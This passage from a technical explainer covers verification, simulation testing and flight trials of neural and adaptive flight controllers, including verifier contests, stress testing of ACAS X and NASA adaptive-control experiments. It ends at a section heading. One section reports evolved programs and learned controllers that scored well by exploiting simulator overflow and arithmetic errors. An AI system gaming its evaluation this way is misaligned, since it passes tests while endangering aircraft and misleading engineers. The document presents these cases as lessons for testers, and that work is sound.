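If all three hold, the aircraft can never reach an unsafe state, however long it flies.

For the 1,000 ft floor, height alone will not do as B. An aircraft at 1,010 ft is above the floor, but if it is descending fast it cannot stop in time. Suppose it is descending at v ft per second and can slow its descent by a ft per second every second. It then needs v²/2a feet to level off, which suggests

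B = height − 1,000 − v²/2a

At 1,080 ft, with v = 40 and a = 8, the aircraft needs 100 ft to level off but has only 80 ft above the floor, so B is −20 and the aircraft will drop below the floor. At 1,150 ft, with the same v and a, B is +50. If the controller always pulls up as hard as it can when B reaches zero, B stays at zero until the aircraft levels off at exactly 1,000 ft.

Few aircraft problems have such a simple formula, so developers can instead train a network, called a neural certificate, to serve as B, often along with the controller. They don't have to trust the training, because a verifier checks the three conditions afterwards. If the verifier finds a counterexample, they add it to the training data and retrain.

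The verifier has to check the conditions over the whole range of states, though, and each added variable multiplies the work. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between verifiers. One of its problem sets had 12 certificates for control tasks with two to six variables. Three verifiers settled all 12, proving six valid and finding counterexamples to the other six.

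Another set of tasks concerned the stability of a small four-rotor drone moving in two dimensions. To make the tasks manageable, their designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. Two verifiers settled all 80 tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Before the proofs could be applied to a real drone, someone would have to bound both the network's error in imitating the equations and the equations' error in describing the drone.

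Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, and only for the states that the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds. If the software reads the sensors every 0.1 seconds and a recovery takes 3 seconds, it has to check 3.2 seconds ahead and finish in less than 0.1 seconds. This avoids checking states that the vehicle never visits. But the software then detects a bad certificate during the flight instead of before it, so the aircraft needs a safe response ready. Their case study was a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

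### Steering from camera pictures

The ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input, and engineers can write down a range for each. Camera pictures are harder to specify. In the TaxiNet problem, a network uses camera pictures to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. Ideally, a proof would show that the network steers towards the centre line for every realistic picture, but nobody has a formula that defines which pictures are realistic.

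Verifying a controller against every possible image does not work, because the verifier would soon find counterexamples that no camera will ever record. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and nearly all of them look like random speckle.

Engineers can instead start from a real picture and let each pixel change slightly. The resulting set is easy to define, but it leaves out most of the image changes that occur on a taxiway. A shadow changes some pixels greatly, and moving the camera changes nearly all of them. One group of tasks in the 2026 contest covered camera movement, for a network that recognises indoor objects, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

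Researchers working on the taxiing problem replaced the camera with a second network, a generator trained to produce taxiway images from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two, each between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. The generator is joined to the steering network, so the verifier analyses a single network with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

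The 2026 contest included 60 tasks based on this combined network. In each, the verifier had to determine whether the steering command stays within a set margin of a simple linear formula across one region of positions and headings. Nine verifiers solved all 60, proving that the margin holds in 59 and finding a counterexample in the other. These results connect the two kinds of proof because, where the margin holds, an analyst can replace the network with the formula plus the margin and then study how the aircraft moves.

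Such a proof covers every picture that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot produce snow, skid marks or a low sun, the proof does not apply to them, and two numbers are few to represent all the weather and light at an airport. Developers have to use sampling and statistics to check whether the generated pictures match what the camera records in service, and this check has the same difficulty with rare conditions as any other test. They can add a monitor to detect unfamiliar pictures, but the monitor needs its own tests.

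### Larger networks and faulty verifiers

Verifiers have improved a great deal since 2017. In the 2026 contest, three of the 13 tools solved all 186 standard ACAS Xu tasks within the limit of 116 seconds per task. The largest network in the contest had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for that network.

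Those 18 proofs concern small changes to particular photographs, so they cover only a tiny part of the inputs that network can receive. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The best tool settled 38 of 60 tasks involving much smaller image networks, though the organisers had picked those tasks partly because they were hard. For a flight controller that reads a dozen sensors, properties of a single decision may well be provable, but whether a proof about the whole flight is feasible still depends on how many variables the aircraft model has.

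A proof from a verifier is also only as reliable as the verifier's code. Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 results in the main part of the contest that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool with a last-minute bug produced 955 of them, but eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one. The count includes false counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, and false proofs, which are much more serious because they could put a dangerous controller on an aircraft.

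False proofs are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answers to difficult tasks. In 2023 the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set of image networks, but the result later turned out to be unsound. In 2026 another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 tasks in a set with the same name, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT's results may be correct, but the set's designers had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, so other tools had little chance of disproving them.

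*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers against known answers. Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks to give a wrong output at chosen inputs and correct outputs nearby, so that the usual quick searches would miss the errors. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these cases must have a bug. The 206 hidden counterexamples exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

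Many proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, and two computers that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different results. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, such counterexamples no longer overturn a proof. For an aircraft, the proof has to cover the network as installed and leave enough margin for the flight computer's rounding errors.

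Assessors would not have to trust the verifier if it wrote out each proof for a separate, much simpler program to check. Engineers could write and review that checker by conventional methods. Checkable proofs would be useful for a tool like Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 contest with no wrong results. Its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding tool, so an assessor would find little reassurance in its development record. Katz and colleagues suggested checkable proofs in 2017. Some tools can now produce them, but Ladner and colleagues still call requiring them in the contest a longer-term goal.

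## Searching for failures in simulation

When a proof about the whole flight would take too much computing, engineers can simulate flights one at a time. A simulator calculates how the aircraft moves over a fraction of a second, gives the controller the resulting sensor readings, and uses the controller's commands to calculate the next movement. This tests the closed loop of controller and aircraft, and lets engineers try conditions too dangerous for a real aircraft.

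Testers use simulators for two purposes, which need different flights. To estimate how often the target-following aircraft keeps its vehicle in range, the company has to simulate flights like the ones its customers will make. To find out how the aircraft might sink below its 1,000 ft floor, the company should look for flights where that happens, even unusual ones. Half the runs in such a search may end in failure, but this does not mean the aircraft would fail on half its flights.

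### Sampling expected flights

The usual way to estimate a failure rate is Monte Carlo testing. The company specifies probability distributions for the wind strength, ground slope, vehicle speed and sensor error it expects in flight. A computer draws a random value from each distribution, simulates the flight and repeats this many times. If the aircraft fails its tracking requirement in 400 of 10,000 runs, the estimated failure rate is 4%, with a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of 0.2 percentage points.

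Random sampling works badly for rare failures. Suppose the aircraft sinks below the altitude floor only if it meets a strong downdraught and its altimeter freezes on the same flight. If each event happens on one flight in 1,000, independently of the other, the aircraft fails on one flight in a million. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million runs.

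Importance sampling makes the dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and then gives each failure less weight. Suppose the company simulates the downdraught on half the runs and, independently, the frozen altimeter on half. A quarter of the runs will then fail. Each condition is 500 times as common as in service, so each failure counts as

(0.001 ÷ 0.5) × (0.001 ÷ 0.5) = 0.000004

If 75 of 300 runs fail, the estimated failure rate is

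(75 ÷ 300) × 0.000004 = 0.000001

or one in a million.

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.000004 |
| Runs needed for a 10% standard error | 100 million | 300 |
| Computing time at one minute per run | 190 years | 5 hours |

The company can save this much only if it knows which conditions cause the failure. Suppose the controller also has an unknown fault that makes it sink below the floor on one flight in 10,000 in ordinary weather with a working altimeter. Only about 75 of the 300 runs have those conditions, so there is a 99% chance that the fault appears in none of them. The company would report a failure rate of one in a million, with a standard error of 10%, when the true rate is about 100 times higher.

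### Falsification

In falsification, a search program called an optimiser looks for a flight that breaks a requirement. It varies the conditions, checks the robustness value after each run and tries to push that value below zero.

For the target-following aircraft, the optimiser might start with calm air, a correct altimeter and no other traffic, and get a robustness value of +400 ft. Adding a downdraught lowers this to +250 ft, so the optimiser keeps the downdraught and tries further changes. An altimeter that reads 60 ft too high lowers the value to +190 ft. Then the optimiser adds another aircraft, which crosses overhead and keeps the controller from climbing just as the ground rises. The value falls to −30 ft, which is a failure. If the three effects add up, any two of them would have left the aircraft above the floor, so testers who tried only one or two at a time would have missed the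 failure.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways to run the search. Some optimisers make small changes and keep those that help, occasionally accepting a worse result to avoid getting stuck. Others grow a tree of possible flights from the starting state until a branch reaches a failure. The tree method needs a measure of how close two states are, but it is unclear how to compare, say, a difference in speed with a difference in the controller's internal settings.

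A search also needs a clear definition of failure. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) uses a simulated F-16 with a conventional autopilot, which in one scenario has to reach a set speed by adjusting the throttle. The paper distinguishes failing to reach that speed in the time allowed from violating the aircraft's safety constraints. An optimiser set only to find "failures" will tend to return whichever kind is easier to produce, and perhaps none of the other.

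The optimiser can vary the controller's settings as well as the weather. *RouthSearch* (2025) looked for harmful settings in ArduPilot and PX4, two hand-written programs that fly drones. ArduPilot's brake mode should stop the aircraft as soon as possible, and it takes no commands from the pilot once it is on. When three of the position controller's settings were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the drone circled endlessly instead of stopping, because the program had no error handling for this case. The fault appears only if somebody chooses bad settings, but it is still dangerous because the aircraft neither stops nor responds to the pilot.

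Falsification tends to find extreme cases. Any small aircraft will sink below the floor in a strong enough downdraught, so the company has to limit the conditions the optimiser can search. Even within those limits, an optimiser minimising the robustness value will often set every condition to its worst at once, a combination that may never occur in service.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee and colleagues' method, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely way to fail instead of the worst. A second piece of software, trained by reinforcement learning, acts as an opponent. At each step of the simulated flight it chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft, and it earns a reward for choices that lead to failure. Its reward has three parts:

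- If the flight ends in a failure, the opponent gets a fixed bonus.
- If the flight ends without one, it loses points equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the flight was from failing.
- At every other step, it gets the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose. This is a larger penalty for an unlikely disturbance than for a likely one.

The reward uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose the target-following aircraft sinks below the floor after either three moderate gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, or one violent gust with a probability of 0.0001. The moderate gusts score 3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 and the violent one scores ln 0.0001 = −9.2. The opponent therefore chooses the moderate gusts, whose combined probability is one in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 for the violent gust.

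If the bonus is large enough, the opponent first learns to cause a failure and then looks for more likely ways to cause it. The reward doesn't depend on how bad the failure is, so the opponent earns the same bonus whether the aircraft dips 1 ft below the floor or hits the ground.

### Stress testing a collision-avoidance system

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X designed to replace TCAS on large aircraft. ACAS Xa advises pilots to climb or descend. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically.

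The FAA supplied the prototype as a compiled program that did not reveal its internal state. The simulator also combined models of sensors, aircraft and pilots. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the opponent chose seeds, the numbers that start a random-number generator, rather than trying to control all of these models directly. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the opponent could return to a promising moment by replaying the seeds that led there, then try new ones.

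The team searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of American radar data. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. Pilots always followed the advice, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The opponent controlled how the pilots flew the rest of the time. The search found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters, and in 25 of another 100 that involved three aircraft. These figures are not collision rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and the opponent searched for the worst outcomes.

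In one encounter, ACAS X advised a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in height during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot, now below the other aircraft, began climbing towards it. ACAS X reversed its advice too late, because the pilot needed time to respond to the new advice as well. Other near collisions involved sudden dives, unusually tight turns, or pilots who first manoeuvred against the advice. Most had several causes, and Lee and colleagues judged that pilots would very rarely fly in these ways.

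One of the three-aircraft failures exposed a design problem. Aircraft with collision avoidance exchange messages in pairs to coordinate which will climb and which will descend. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages stays level while the others go around it. In this encounter, all three received conflicting messages and got the same advice, so they kept converging without separating in height. The ACAS X developers already knew this could happen and were working on it, but the search found the problem independently, without access to the program's internal logic.

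When Lee and colleagues gave ordinary random sampling the same computing time, it found no near collisions. Random sampling was still the right method for testing whether ACAS X was safer than TCAS overall. For that comparison, engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used far larger sets of simulated encounters, including one of 75 million.

Lee and colleagues also ran both systems side by side and looked for encounters in which only one of them failed:

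| Method | ACAS X | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of 75 million encounters | 3.6 near collisions per 10,000 encounters | 4.4 per 10,000 |
| Search for failures that the other system avoids, from 2,700 starting situations | 28 failures, from 10 starting situations | 39 failures, from 22 starting situations |

In the random samples, ACAS X reduced the risk by about 17% on this set and by up to 54% on others. The side-by-side search shows a tradeoff in the design of ACAS X. It tends to alert later than TCAS, which helped it halve the number of alerts in one comparison, but late alerts leave less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. In one of the failures that only TCAS had, the aircraft crossed in height three times because each response came after the situation had changed.

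### A learned runway detector

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure but does not estimate how often the system fails. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that does both. They tested it on a neural network that finds the runway in pictures from a camera on the front of an aircraft, so that the aircraft can work out its position while landing itself. The company Xwing developed the network, funded the work and employed two of the four authors.

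The flight simulator X-Plane produced the pictures. The team varied the angle of the approach path between 1° and 7° and the distance to the runway between 0.1 and 4 nautical miles. It gave angles near 3° the highest probability, because a normal approach is at about that angle, and made shorter distances more likely. A run counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

To reduce the number of runs, Moss and colleagues used a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts from the runs so far where the network will fail. It also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. In each round the method chose three new points to test:

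- a point where the surrogate was very uncertain, to look for unknown failures
- a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure, to locate it more exactly
- a point inside a predicted failure region, chosen with a preference for conditions that are likely in service

After 333 rounds, the network had missed the runway in 571 of 999 runs. The team then applied the surrogate to a grid of 250,000 points, weighted each by how likely it was to occur in service, and estimated that the network would miss the runway 0.58% of the time. At that rate, random sampling would have produced only about six failures in 999 runs. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's estimates were within 1% of the true values.

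The estimate for the runway detector is less certain than that, because nobody knows the true value and the estimate depends heavily on the assumed probabilities of each angle and distance. Moss and colleagues emphasise this and suggest learning the probabilities from recorded flights. They think the method can handle more variables, but the 999 runs covered only two, leaving out roll, time of day, changing weather and other runways.

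The 0.58% is also a rate per picture, not per landing. If misses in successive pictures were independent, the network would miss three in a row about twice in ten million attempts. But the next picture comes from almost the same angle and distance, so a network that misses one will probably miss the next. Testers would have to simulate the whole landing to find out whether this endangers the aircraft. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the more general point that a high score for one model does not show that the complete system behaves correctly.

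According to Moss and colleagues, engineers were using the method in 2023 to supplement the evidence for FAA certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the usual DO-178C procedures. This seems sensible, because engineers can learn little from those procedures about how a trained network behaves.

### A fault in adaptive flight control

Software that learns during flight gives testers more to vary, because its behaviour depends on how fast it learns. In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (2010), Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet tested a research model from NASA's Intelligent Flight Control project. A conventional controller flew the simulated aircraft, while neural networks adjusted its commands to make the aircraft behave like a reference model.

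The team varied 11 settings, eight in the conventional controller and three that governed learning. Dividing each setting's range into five parts gave about 49 million combinations. The team used 487 of these, chosen so that for any three settings, every combination of parts appeared at least once. Each run lasted ten seconds, with the simulated pilot moving the controls in all three axes at once.

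The team did not have the model's requirements, so it looked for behaviour that would be wrong in almost any aircraft. Examples were a roll rate above 200° per second, a jump in height of more than 1,000 ft between steps 0.005 seconds apart, and an output that was infinite or not a number. Computers produce "not a number" when a calculation, such as infinity divided by infinity, has no meaningful answer.

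Slightly more than half of the runs ended with outputs that were not numbers. A learning program found that one setting, the strength of the response to roll errors, was closely linked to the failures. Fewer than 10% of runs succeeded when this setting was between 0.54 and 0.60. But failures also occurred at lower values, so limiting the setting would not have solved the problem.

Next, Thompson and colleagues repeated the 487 runs without the neural networks, and these failures disappeared. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the network that adjusted roll and found a moment when every input was a normal number but the output was not. A model checker, which can trace code step by step, had run out of memory on the whole system but could handle this one network. It showed that the code passed a number to an exponential function without checking its size. Exponentials grow so fast that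 even a moderately large input can produce a result too large for the computer to store. The failures stopped after the team limited that input.

The system included neural networks because they might keep a damaged aircraft flying, but they introduced a fault that the conventional controller did not have. Thompson and colleagues say the fault could have been fatal on a real aircraft. Nobody had planted it for the test, and the team found it without knowing what the designers intended. However, it was easy to find once someone ran the model, because it appeared in half the runs and produced an output that is always wrong. A normal-looking but harmful command would have been harder to detect.

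### Programs that exploited a simulator

In Thompson and colleagues' model, a number that grew too large exposed a bad controller, but a similar error in the simulator can hide one. *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (Feldt, 1998) describes a system for stopping aircraft on a runway. The aircraft catches a cable attached to tape on two drums, and software sets the brake pressure on the drums after every 10 m of cable. The software must stop the aircraft within 335 m without breaking the cable, damaging the aircraft or subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 times the force of gravity.

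Feldt had a computer write the software by genetic programming, which starts with a population of random programs, scores each one in a simulator, and combines and alters the best to make the next generation. Low forces and a stop near the target distance gave a good score.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes programs for this task that earned perfect scores by causing an overflow in the simulator. An overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the memory set aside for it, so the computer stores a wrong number. If it stores a very large force as a very small one, the simulator records a gentle stop. The programs scored well because the recorded force was low, but on a real runway they could have destroyed the aircraft. The collection describes the system as being on an aircraft carrier, whereas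 Feldt's papers describe a runway, so other details of the anecdote may also be inexact.

A simple calculation can expose this kind of error. The heaviest, fastest aircraft that the system must stop has 88.1 million joules of energy. To absorb this within 335 m, the brakes have to exert an average force of

88,100,000 ÷ 335 ≈ 263,000 newtons

Air resistance and friction would help a little, but the simulator is wrong if it reports a much smaller force for a successful stop.

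In his published experiment, Feldt tested 80 evolved programs on 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. The best program passed 96.1% of the cases, and the average was 87%. None was perfect, so these programs were presumably not exploiting the overflow. Feldt warns that the environment used to score the programs is a single point of failure, because an error in it affects every program that evolves there.

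A score can also miss the intent because the requirement is poor, even if the simulator is accurate. *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (Feldt, 1999) reports on 400 evolved programs. Many exceeded the limit on the force at the aircraft's hook in clusters of cases, because the requirement gave that limit only for certain masses and speeds. Feldt suggests asking the client whether a limit that varies smoothly with mass and speed would be closer to what they want.

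Controllers trained by reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator in the same way. In another anecdote from the 2018 collection, simulated swimming creatures learned to twitch small body parts rapidly, because errors in the simulator's arithmetic then pushed them through the water. If the company trains and tests its controller in the same simulator, a controller that relies on such errors will pass the tests too. The company should at least test the controller in a separately written simulator.

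The optimisers used in testing can also exploit simulator errors and find a "failure" that could never happen in the air. This wastes time, but it does less harm than a false success, because engineers examine the failure and may then correct the simulator.

### The gap between simulator and aircraft

Even a simulator without programming errors leaves things out. Feldt's omitted the inertia of the hydraulic brakes and the stretching of the tape, which can make the aircraft oscillate. Lee and colleagues' simulator had no sensor noise, which probably made ACAS X look safer than it was. It also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, which made some of the sudden manoeuvres look more likely than they are. Because omissions can bias results in either direction, testers cannot assume that a simulator overestimates risk.

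Testers can measure the gap between simulation and real flight by flying some of the simulated cases and comparing the results. Moss and colleagues suggest choosing a representative set of points that are safe to fly, then checking whether the runway detector gives the same outputs on real pictures as on simulated ones.

The company with the target-following aircraft could do this for height. Suppose it flies 20 sorties over gentle ground, then simulates each one with the wind it measured that day. If the real aircraft's lowest point is on average 30 ft below the simulated one, with a standard deviation of 25 ft, a simulated robustness value of +40 is too small to count as a pass. The company could require at least +80, which allows for the average difference plus two standard deviations.

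However, this measures the gap only in conditions that are safe to fly. The simulator may be much less accurate over a steep ridge in strong wind, where the air is turbulent and the company most needs the simulation. The company can approach those conditions gradually, by flying nearer the ridge at a greater height, but it will still have to rely on the simulator alone for the most dangerous cases.

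The assumed probabilities of the conditions need to be checked separately. In the importance-sampling example, if strong downdraughts are twice as common in service as the company assumes, the true rate of floor violations is twice the estimate, even with an accurate simulator.

### When a search finds nothing

In Lee and colleagues' tests with two aircraft, the opponent found no near collision in 82 of the 100 encounters. They point out that in each of these, either no near collision was possible from the starting position or the opponent failed to find one. Thompson and colleagues likewise say that simulation testing cannot guarantee that a system is safe.

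If 10,000 random simulated flights produce no failures, the 3/n rule gives a statistical upper limit on the failure rate of three in 10,000 flights, provided the simulator and the assumed conditions are accurate. A search of 10,000 runs that finds no failures does not give such a limit by itself, because the optimiser does not sample flights in proportion to how often they occur.

A search also works poorly when the robustness value does not fall as the inputs approach a failure. Suppose the target-following controller flies normally at every wind direction except exactly north, where a programming error makes it dive. The robustness value stays at +400 for all other directions, so it cannot guide the optimiser towards north, and the optimiser finds the fault only by luck.

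Testers can measure how good a search is by planting known faults in copies of the controller. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults, its failure to find any in the real controller is more convincing. But this applies only to faults similar to the planted ones. If all 20 faults make the controller climb too late, finding 19 of them is little evidence that the search would find a fault that makes the controller dive in a north wind.

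## Flight experiments with software that adapts in the air

A search in simulation examines one version of a controller, but adaptive software keeps changing in flight, so the version that fails may not be the one that passed its tests. Engineers have worked on adaptive software since the 1960s, when an early form flew on the X-15 rocket plane and contributed to a fatal crash. They are interested in it because a controller designed for an undamaged aircraft may be unable to fly a damaged one.

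Many aircraft already adjust their controls for speed and altitude using settings that engineers calculated beforehand. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, points out that engineers can test each setting in the conditions it is meant for. However, no table of settings can cover every way an aircraft might be damaged.

### How a controller adapts

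A gain is a number that sets how strongly a controller responds. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) describes a common design in which a reference model calculates how the aircraft should respond to each command. The software compares this with the actual response and changes the gains to reduce the difference.

Suppose the target-following aircraft receives a command to roll at r degrees per second. Its reference model has a roll rate m, and the aircraft has a roll rate p:

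rate of change of m = 2 × (r − m)

rate of change of p = 2 × (λkr − p)

Here k is the gain, and λ is the effectiveness of the ailerons, the surfaces that roll the aircraft. In a healthy aircraft both are 1, so the aircraft behaves exactly like the model. If damage halves λ, the gain has to rise to 2 to make up for it. The simplest update rule is

rate of change of k = γ × (m − p) × r

where γ is the adaptation rate. If the aircraft rolls too slowly, the gain rises, and if it rolls too fast, the gain falls. With γ = 0.1, a command of 10° per second and an error of 2° per second, the gain rises by 2 per second.

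A higher adaptation rate corrects the error sooner, but it also makes the aircraft less tolerant of delay. Sensors, computers and actuators all add delay, so the software keeps making changes before it can measure the effect of earlier ones. The table shows what happens when the ailerons lose half their effectiveness during a steady command of 10° per second. Without adaptation, the error would grow to 5° per second and stay there.

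| Adaptation rate γ | Largest error, with no delay | Delay beyond which oscillations grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7° per second | 2.7 s |
| 0.1 | 2.1° per second | 0.21 s |
| 1 | 0.9° per second | 0.02 s |

Larger commands also reduce the tolerable delay. With γ = 0.1, doubling the command to 20° per second reduces it from 0.21 to 0.05 seconds, because a larger command makes the gain change faster and increases the effect of each change. An aircraft could therefore pass a test with gentle commands but start to oscillate when given larger ones.

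### Why a stability proof is not enough

Engineers often prove that an adaptive controller is stable by finding a quantity that measures how far the system is from perfect behaviour and never increases. For the example above, one such quantity is

V = (m − p)² + 2(1 − λk)² ÷ (λγ)

The first term is the tracking error squared, and the second measures how wrong the gain is. Substituting the three equations into the rate of change of V gives −4(m − p)², which is never positive. The proof works for every adaptation rate above zero, including the one in the table at which a delay of 0.03 seconds would make the system unstable. The mathematics is right, but the equations leave out delay, the bending of the wings and the limits on how fast the ailerons can move. Engineers call these omitted effects unmodelled dynamics.

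The proof also assumes that λ is positive and stays constant after the damage. If λ became negative, so that the ailerons rolled the aircraft the wrong way, the update rule would increase the error. Jacklin adds that such proofs do not guarantee how fast the controller learns, and a damaged aircraft may have only seconds to recover. Engineers can calculate how much extra gain or delay a fixed controller tolerates before it becomes unstable, but these margins have no single value when the gains keep changing.

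### Testing software that will change

Certification requires software to behave in service as it did in its tests, according to Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*. Adaptive software can meet this requirement in a narrow sense, because it gives the same outputs if it starts from the same state and receives the same inputs. But if a pilot switches it on mid-flight or the computer restarts, the starting state will differ from the one in the tests.

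Suppose ice halves the effectiveness of the target-following aircraft's ailerons, and the controller raises its gain to 2 to compensate. When the ice falls off, a command to roll at 10° per second produces a roll of 20° per second until the gain comes back down. Testers would have to try the sequence of icing, adaptation and sudden recovery to find this problem, because testing the controller with its original gain would not reveal it.

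When the aircraft is tracking well, its commands hardly change, and the learning software may start fitting its parameters to sensor noise. Engineers can stop the learning when the error is small, but this leaves some errors uncorrected. They can also add small deliberate control movements to give the software something to learn from, though this makes the aircraft fly slightly worse. Jacklin and colleagues consider both methods hard to verify by analysis.

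### A neural network on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project, which also produced the research model with the exponential fault, put learning neural networks on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in the 2000s. Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* analyses flights from the first stage, in which a network learned how the aircraft responded to its controls but had no influence on those controls. Engineers could then examine what the network had learned before letting it affect the flying.

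A later version added the network's corrections to the commands of a conventional controller. In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report a test in which software froze one of the two stabilators, the moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. With one frozen, a pitch command has only half its usual pitching effect and also rolls the aircraft.

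Pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and tracked a target in a 3g turn, with and without adaptation. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). NASA aimed to improve handling by one level, or about three points on the scale. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll because their corrections were out of sync with the aircraft's response.

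In another test, NASA made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the nose, responded to the airflow. Adaptation improved the stability margins and made the aircraft behave more like its reference model. But the network's weights kept changing as long as the pilot was manoeuvring, so engineers never had a fixed version of the controller to test.

Slides by Bosworth show two safeguards in the update rule. Small errors did not change the weights, and each weight had a limit. The research software ran on one processor with no backup, so the pilot needed the aircraft's ordinary controls to fall back on. The crew could also remove the simulated damage. This made the experiment reasonably safe, but it did not show whether the network could help an aircraft with a real frozen stabilator return safely.

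### Simpler designs on an F/A-18

NASA next tested whether a much simpler controller would do as well. In *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues compared three designs on a modified F/A-18. The simplest had one adaptive parameter for pitch and one for roll, with a basic update rule like the one above. The second had a more elaborate rule, and the third added another parameter for each axis. The simulated damage reduced the aircraft's natural damping, which normally makes pitching and rolling motions die away. The companion tests in *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, used failures that made pitch commands cause roll and roll commands cause pitch.

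After ten flights in 2011, NASA concluded that the simpler controllers had improved tracking and handling about as much as the F-15's network. This matters for testing because the network had seven weights for pitch alone. Dividing each weight into ten ranges gives ten million combinations, compared with ten for a single parameter.

The flights also revealed several ways the pilot and the controller could work against each other, and NASA identified design changes to prevent them. If the aircraft rolls too slowly, for example, the pilot pushes harder while the controller raises the gain, and the aircraft overshoots. A simulation with a fixed series of commands would not reveal this, because the commands don't adapt as a pilot does.

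NASA later used an F/A-18 to test an even narrower kind of adaptation for its Space Launch System rocket. The method, Adaptive Augmenting Control, multiplies the strength of the whole attitude controller by one changing number (*Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*). NASA made it part of the rocket's standard autopilot design. It had much less freedom than the F-15's network, which probably made it easier to accept.

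### Subscale aircraft and an unknown airframe

Remotely flown models allow harsher tests because nobody is aboard. NASA's AirSTAR project used a small-scale model of an airliner to test several controllers, including an L1 adaptive controller. An L1 controller estimates errors very quickly but passes its corrections through a filter, which removes changes too fast for the actuators to follow. Wilkinson and colleagues say this separates the speed of adaptation from robustness, so engineers can make the controller adapt faster without reducing its tolerance of delay.

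The guarantee still depends on the filter and on assumptions about the aircraft. Some control theorists argue that an L1 controller with very fast adaptation behaves much like a fixed one. If they are right, the controller would be easier to analyse, but less of its benefit would come from learning.

In one series of eight AirSTAR flights, a pilot tried nine control modes, three of them adaptive, while software reduced the model's stability and control. At a safe height, the pilot had to correct a sideways offset as if approaching a runway. The adaptive designs received the best ratings overall, and every controller did better than flying with no assistance. However, one pilot gave all the ratings, so they may partly reflect that pilot's technique.

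NASA's Learn-to-Fly project went further and gave the software no aerodynamic model of the aircraft. The software moved all the control surfaces at once, measured the effects and built a model as it flew. The magazine Aerospace America describes a test at Fort A.P. Hill in Virginia in which researchers put a model aeroplane into an unstable state. The aeroplane pitched up and down for less than two seconds, then levelled off. The organisers said a human pilot had failed to level it by remote control moments earlier.

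This is impressive evidence that the method can work, but a tester can learn little from a single success about how often it does. To judge reliability, the tester would want the results of every attempt, including the failures. To judge safety, the tester would also want to know how far the aircraft departed from level flight while the software was learning, since an airliner close to the ground may not have two seconds to spare.

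### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

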